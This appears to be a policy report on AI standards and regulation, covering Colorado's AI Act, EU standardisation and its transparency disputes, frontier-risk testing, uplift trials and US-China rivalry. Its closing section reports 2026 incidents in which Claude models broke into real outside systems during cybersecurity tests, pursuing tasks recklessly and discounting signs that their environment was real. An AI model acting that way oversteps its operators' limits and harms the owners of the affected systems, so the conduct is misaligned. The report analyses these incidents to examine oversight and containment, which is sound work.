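Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, went further and required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, whether or not anyone intended it. A company had a defence if it found and cured a violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise complied with the latest version of the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent framework. Colorado thus accepted ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission rejected for Article 17, as part of a defence. In 2025 the legislature postponed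 the act from February to 30 June 2026, which gave it another session to rework the act. The 2024 defence may have changed since, so companies would need to check the wording now in force before relying on it.

NIST is revising its framework, so the phrases "most recent version" and "latest version" now have consequences. If NIST removes material on bias or misinformation from the profile, a company in Texas will need to do less to qualify for the defence, without any vote by the Texas legislature. NIST could also add demands. Companies can limit their exposure to these changes by choosing another recognised framework, but they may then have to argue in court that it qualifies.

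The EU avoids this problem by citing a dated edition. The Commission cited EN 18286:2026, and a later edition will give no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites that one too. Public officials therefore look at each change before it acquires legal effect. However, the cited edition can fall behind the technology, which is a concern when a standard takes more than three years to produce.

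### Who controls the content

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a non-profit that investigates corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees AI standards. It argued that cited standards form part of EU law, yet private bodies write them, a few large companies dominate the work, and the minutes and the experts' affiliations are secret. It concluded that these rules lack the openness and democratic control that EU law should have.

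Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice support the claim about legal status. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) concerned an Irish building whose floors cracked because of defective rock filling. The Court held that it could interpret the European standard for the filling because a cited harmonised standard forms part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits asked the Commission for copies of four standards, most of them on toy safety. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them, since people should be able to read the law.

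The Commission accepts both rulings but says that they apply only once a standard has been cited. In its answer to the Ombudsman, it argues that a draft has no legal effect and that minutes and experts' contributions never become law. This is a fair reading of the cases, but it doesn't address the practical complaint that experts have already made the choices in a standard by the time the public has a right to see it.

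Private bodies write the standards, but the Commission points out that it requests them, monitors the drafting and refuses to cite any that fall short. The European Parliament or a member state can also lodge a formal objection to a cited standard. These powers are substantial, but they work mainly as a veto. The Commission says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows EU procedure and meets the legal requirements. It also decides formal objections, so it judges complaints about standards it has approved.

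For many products this division of labour causes little trouble, because lawmakers can decide how safe a toy should be and chemists can work out the test. With AI, the policy decision is harder to separate from the technical work. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* notes that the standards bodies will have to address "broader discretionary choices" about how to design and use high-risk systems so as to protect fundamental rights. One such choice, which technical knowledge cannot settle, is how many qualified applicants a hiring system may wrongly reject.

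The evidence on whether industry dominates JTC 21 is weak on both sides. The Commission cites a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. This counts against the claim of industry dominance, but the Commission gives no response rate, and "independents" could include consultants with industry clients. A headcount also does not show who does the drafting, and experts whose employers pay for their time can attend more meetings than volunteers can. The Commission concedes that it holds no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

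The Commission also argues that industry should play a central part because the standards require technical expertise to write and companies are their main users. Other groups have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group. EU grants help fund this work, averaging €1.37 million a year for the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions, though these sums cover standards on every subject. The Commission acknowledges that such organisations still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part.

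The complaint is strongest on secrecy. CEN and CENELEC do not let their working documents circulate outside the bodies that cooperate in the work. Their code of conduct also bars participants from revealing who said what, or whom they work for, without consent. The Commission defends this by citing copyright and commercial interest, and notes that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. Commercial interest may justify withholding a draft that CEN and CENELEC's members hope to sell, but it is a poor reason for hiding who employs the people writing it.

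The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that the responsible department did not receive JTC 21's agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing the experts' affiliations. It later said, in a footnote to its answer to the Ombudsman, that five officials in the supervising unit can open the committee's folders. The statements are compatible, and together they show how an institution can follow a process closely and still have little to disclose about it.

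The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission again on 30 April 2026. In her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she observed that the Court had ruled only on finished standards and had not decided whether the public interest might also require disclosing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

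In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, the European Ombudsman finds no maladministration. She concludes that the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to bring in more of civil society. She also encourages the Commission to press the standards bodies for greater transparency and makes several non-binding suggestions. But an ombudsman examines how an institution does its job, and it is for the EU's lawmakers to decide whether private committees should settle questions about fundamental rights at all.

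## Can standards address the risks of the most capable AI models?

Frontier risk is the risk of severe, large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The harm could come from misuse, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon, or from loss of control, when a model takes dangerous actions that nobody told it to take. Existing standards can help developers assign responsibilities, keep records and respond to incidents, but they do not yet offer a reliable way to decide when a model is too dangerous to release.

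### The case for standards

The argument for using standards against frontier risk has three premises:

- Leading developers have safety practices that someone can write down.
- A published standard spreads those practices to other companies and countries.
- Laws, buyers and insurers then give companies a reason to follow it.

Peter Cihon made much of this argument in *Standards for AI Governance*, a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Cihon pointed out that international standards had already spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries, and that market pressure and trade rules encourage the adoption of such standards.

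Cihon was largely right about the institutions. ISO and IEC became the main international venue for AI standards, companies in several countries hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and China adopted the text as a national standard in 2024. Cihon also warned, correctly, that the committees were concentrating on market efficiency and ethics and might neglect safety in research. ISO/IEC 42001 applies equally to a frontier laboratory and a shop that uses a chatbot, and none of its controls deals specifically with biological weapons or with models that escape a test environment.

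The report advised laboratories to develop their own standards in parallel and bring them to the international bodies later. So far they have mostly just developed their own. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents. Each describes levels of dangerous capability, tests that show whether a model has reached them, and the safeguards the company will then apply. Developers can write their practices down, but each company sets its own levels and can revise them when it likes.

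### Whether the tests are ready

A common standard would need tests that give similar results when different people run them. NIST's most direct attempt to describe good practice is AI 800-1, a set of voluntary guidelines on misuse. Its second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful content such as sexual images of children. It gives developers seven objectives: identify possible misuse, plan how to manage it, protect the model from unauthorised access, measure the risk, reduce it before deployment, monitor and respond to misuse, and disclose how they do this.

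The draft concerns marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it, and acknowledges that this is hard to measure. A harmful act usually takes a chain of steps, and a model may help with only a few of them. Testers cannot safely or ethically imitate every attacker. A low-cost test may also indicate a danger that disappears under realistic conditions. The U.S. AI Safety Institute concluded that best practices for evaluating capabilities and measuring misuse "remain in flux".

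NIST took comments on the draft until 15 March 2025 (*Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*) and appears not to have issued a final version since. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), in a later update, describes the project as still active in August 2025, but that is weak evidence of its current status. The draft was based partly on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in the same month the draft appeared. This may have slowed the work.

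The draft also leaves out accidental harm, which is a large gap. In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation had asked for the first version to cover networks of interacting AI systems and include a way to report misuse after release. Even with those additions, guidelines on deliberate misuse would not cover what a developer should do about a model that exceeds its instructions.

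The institute behind AI 800-1 has changed its name twice. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and still had that name in July 2026, when its director resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By October it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), presumably because of the presidential order on terminology described earlier. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" (SI) in the order means whatever US law already defines as AI, although the president's science adviser was given 60 days to draft a new definition. "SI" in a NIST title therefore does not imply a system more intelligent than people.

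NIST has since worked on narrower questions. In January 2026 it asked for comments on a draft about automated benchmarks, in which software runs a model through a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. The draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, said that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". Another first draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), followed on 24 November 2026 and is open for comments until 22 February 2027.

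Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model. To measure it, a researcher can give one group a model and another group only ordinary tools such as a search engine, then compare how many people in each group complete a task. Suppose 12 of 100 novices succeed with the model and 8 of 100 succeed without it. The estimated uplift is 4 percentage points, but with groups of this size the 95% confidence interval is about minus 4 to plus 12, so the model might give no help or more than double the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points, the researcher would need nearly 900 people in each group.

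A standard could specify much of how researchers run such a trial, including the participants' skills, the time they get, the tools available to the comparison group, and whether the model's safeguards are on. That would make companies' results easier to compare. But no trial can determine whether an uplift of 4 points is acceptable, because that depends on how bad the outcome would be and who should bear the risk.

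The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) at the University of California, Berkeley, has tried to make the existing frameworks more demanding with a profile for general-purpose models that adapts the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 23894. Version 1.1, published in January 2025, advises developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, to have people deliberately try to make the model cause harm, and to use the results when deciding whether to proceed. The profile improves on the NIST framework for companies that want to be strict, though a lax company could follow the advice and still set its thresholds high.

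In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) argues that ISO certification shows only that a company followed procedures, and proposes licensing each use of an AI system instead. A system would receive five scores, for risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability, and regulators would approve it only if the lowest score met a threshold. However, the proposal defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, so as written, a more dangerous system would score higher and pass more easily. Reversing the scale would fix that, but nobody yet has a dependable method for producing the scores.

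NIST's approach is sounder for now. It standardises how evaluators design and report tests, and defers pass marks until the measurements are better. The drawback is that developers keep deciding for themselves what level of danger is tolerable.

### Whether standards can keep up

The EU first requested AI standards in May 2023 and cited the first one in October 2026, about 41 months later. OpenAI released GPT-4 two months before that request and GPT-5 in August 2025, more than a year before the standard was cited. Anthropic went from Claude 3 to Claude 4 in 14 months. At that pace, a test method that took as long as the European standard would be almost three model generations old when it gained legal effect.

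This comparison is somewhat unfair to standards bodies. The European standard covers quality management, and a rule about who approves a release does not go out of date with each new model the way tests do. A set of hacking tasks that separates weak models from strong ones may be useless to an evaluator a year later, when every leading model can complete them all.

Agencies can respond to new problems faster because they don't need a vote by national standards bodies. Three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) in October, less than three months after Anthropic first disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. The agencies recommend ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents, which are AI systems that take actions on their own. The practices cover preparation,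 detection, response, recovery and reporting, and build on NIST's existing cybersecurity guidance, which probably made them quicker to write.

NIST had also started work on AI incidents earlier, with a workshop in May 2026 that more than 400 people attended. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's bulletin on the findings, lists an update of the agency's main guide to cybersecurity incidents among the areas for future work. The October guidance is therefore a stopgap until documents that take longer to produce are ready.

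Frameworks developed quickly can be less open than official standards. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported. While a framework is unpublished, other companies cannot copy it and outsiders cannot judge its quality. An official standard takes longer partly because people outside the drafting group can review it and object.

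### Legal weight in the EU and California

For its rules on general-purpose models, the EU chose a code of practice, a faster instrument than a standard. Independent experts began drafting it in September 2024, with close to a thousand participants, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of models with "systemic risk". Under the AI Act, any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to be in this category.

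A company that signs this chapter must consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It writes a safety framework, evaluates its model, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and sends a report to the Commission's AI Office. It must also track and report serious incidents. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to the AI Office.

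Signing the code is voluntary, but the underlying legal duties apply whether or not a provider signs. The Act lets providers rely on the code to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists, though the code does not create a presumption of conformity. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

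The EU GPAI Code of Practice was written in under a year and still needs interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, covers one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for risk. Providers must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. The study provides a checklist because it found the need for clarification greatest here. ISO and other standards bodies have long experience with organisational questions of this kind, and answering them does not depend on better tests of dangerous capabilities.

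The AI Act provides for harmonised standards for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. But the Commission's June 2025 request covers only the high-risk rules, and the Commission does not appear to have made a separate request for general-purpose models. Given how long the first standard took, the code is likely to remain the main route to compliance for years.

California relies on disclosure through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must explain in the framework how they incorporate national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices, how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and how they use outside evaluators.

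SB 53 does not name a standard or require certification. A developer could write that it draws on the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 without telling readers much about its models. Disclosure is more useful when it is specific, because the state can penalise a developer for breaking its own published commitments. If standards bodies later agree on a good method for measuring uplift, SB 53 would also press developers to explain whether they use it.

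An insurer can offer a discount for following a standard only if compliance predicts smaller losses, and catastrophic losses from frontier models are too rare to provide data on whether it does.

### Rivalry between the United States and China

A standard that only American and European developers followed would leave out some of the world's leading laboratories. Cihon hoped that international standards bodies could bridge such divisions, but governments have increasingly treated those bodies as places to compete.

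The tone of US policy has changed more than its basic preference for industry-led standards. NIST's 2019 plan told federal agencies to do more AI standards work. The Biden administration's 2023 national standards strategy called for more investment and wider participation, and a July 2024 NIST plan proposed engaging with other countries and sorted topics by how ready they were for standardisation. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is more openly adversarial. It directs officials to use the US position in international bodies to promote innovation and American values and to "counter authoritarian influence", and it accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

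TC260, the committee behind China's generative AI standard, issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. A second version, issued a year later, covers loss of human control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Like its NIST counterpart, it describes risks and countermeasures without setting pass marks for dangerous capabilities. Three days after the White House published its plan, China released a plan for global AI governance that supported work through ISO, IEC and the ITU.

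Experts from the two countries still work together, and both countries have held leading posts on ISO and IEC's joint AI committee, which has published dozens of standards by consensus. This is good evidence that rivals can agree on terms and management processes, but weak evidence that they could agree on tests for weapons capabilities, because each side would have to reveal which dangers worry it and how well it can measure them.

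Rivalry between the United States and China probably explains less of the failure to agree on a standard for frontier models than people often suggest. The United States and its allies have no common pass mark for these models either, although their government testing bodies have run joint exercises without China. Immature tests and secrecy would delay a standard even if the two countries were on good terms.

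### Anthropic's certificate and the 2026 incidents

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, it disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

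A three-year certificate issued around the announcement would still have been valid at the time of the disclosures if Anthropic had passed its annual audits. The certificate's scope matters more, because a certificate that covers commercial products might not cover the teams that test models before release. The announcement alone is not enough to tell whether this one did.

If the tests were in scope, several parts of ISO/IEC 42001 would bear on them:

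- Under clauses 6 and 8, an auditor could ask whether the risk assessment considered a test environment with an accidental route to the internet.
- If Anthropic had adopted the Annex A controls on testing and event logs, the auditor could ask how it checked that the environment was isolated and what its logs recorded.
- Under clause 9, the auditor could ask why monitoring and internal audits did or did not catch the problem.
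- Clause 10 requires the company to look for the causes of a nonconformity and check whether similar ones exist or could occur. With four incidents, that last check is especially important.

Annex A also has a control on planning how to tell users about incidents, but the owners of the outside systems were not necessarily users of Claude, so a plan limited to users could miss the people most directly affected. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA fits this case better. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits, and its ten practices include coordinating with affected parties.

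The incidents do not prove that Anthropic breached ISO/IEC 42001, since a company can follow a sound process and still make a serious mistake. But the certificate gave outsiders little reason to believe that the test environments were secure, because management-system auditors do not normally try to break out of such environments. A laboratory could provide that assurance by hiring independent specialists to attack its containment before each major test and publishing their findings.
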